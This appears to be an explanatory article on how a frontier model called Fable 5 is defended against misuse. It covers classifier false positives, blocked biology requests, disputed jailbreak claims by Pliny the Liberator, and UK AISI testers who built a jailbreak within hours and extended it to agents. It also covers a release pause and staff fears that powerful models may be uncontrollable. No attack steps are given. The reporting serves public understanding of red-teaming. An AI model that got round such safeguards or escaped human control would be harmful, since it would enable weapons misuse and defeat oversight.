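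Outsiders also have trouble checking false positives. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the classifier with harmless academic questions, but notes that its rates apply only to the time of the test, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

The remaining blocks are harder to remove. Fable 5 still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says professionals can't yet use it for biology research or drug development. Some of that work overlaps with weapons work. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

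Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. If such programmes work, the defence stays practical for researchers who can prove who they are. Everyone else still has no access to the most useful part of the model's knowledge of biology.

### Claims of broader jailbreaks

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny published screenshots as evidence and said the model had given useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that getting a model past its own refusals leaves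 the separate classifiers in place, and that a review of recent use had found no successful attempt to get dangerous content.

Pliny's screenshots don't establish a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic did not confirm one. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The usual definition only requires getting past the model's safety training, whether or not the answer is useful.

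Professional testers at UK AISI found a more serious jailbreak, according to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5. They developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. CNAS does not call the jailbreak universal, and Anthropic said in both of its June statements that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. FAR.AI also found none when it tried 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques, but it did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

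None of these claims is a confirmed universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but UK AISI's result suggests that the best attackers can still make quick progress against the strongest safeguards Anthropic had released. Sorting serious reports from weak ones also takes continuous work. Since June, Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one.

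### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches. The pause is to last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

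Some news coverage confused this pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. That delay is meant to give Anthropic time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the two and notes that existing models stayed available, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November.

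Misuse is also only one reason for holding models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe their employers can safely release their most powerful internal models. Their main worry is that people may be unable to control such models, and a better jailbreak filter would not fix that.

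The release pause is the strongest evidence in these events that defences are falling behind. The company had some of the most heavily tested classifiers in the industry and a strong commercial reason to launch, but it decided that the classifiers were not good enough for its next models. This doesn't mean that the classifiers had become weaker. If each successful attack on a new model would do more harm, a classifier that was good enough for the old model may no longer be enough, even if it lets through no more attacks than before.

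Anthropic has not said which attacks its classifiers failed to stop or how far short they fell, so it's hard to judge how difficult the gap will be to close. If the company releases the models after a short delay, with no more false positives than before, the defences will have caught up after a lag. If the pauses grow longer with each generation of models, or every release needs a wider safety margin than the last, the case that the defences are becoming impractical will be much stronger.

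Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but that good choices can make them very small. Anthropic is therefore applying the looser standard of very small risk, and even that has now kept some of its models off the market. But the standard applies only to Anthropic, so delaying these models will prevent less harm if a competitor releases an equally capable one with weaker safeguards in the meantime.
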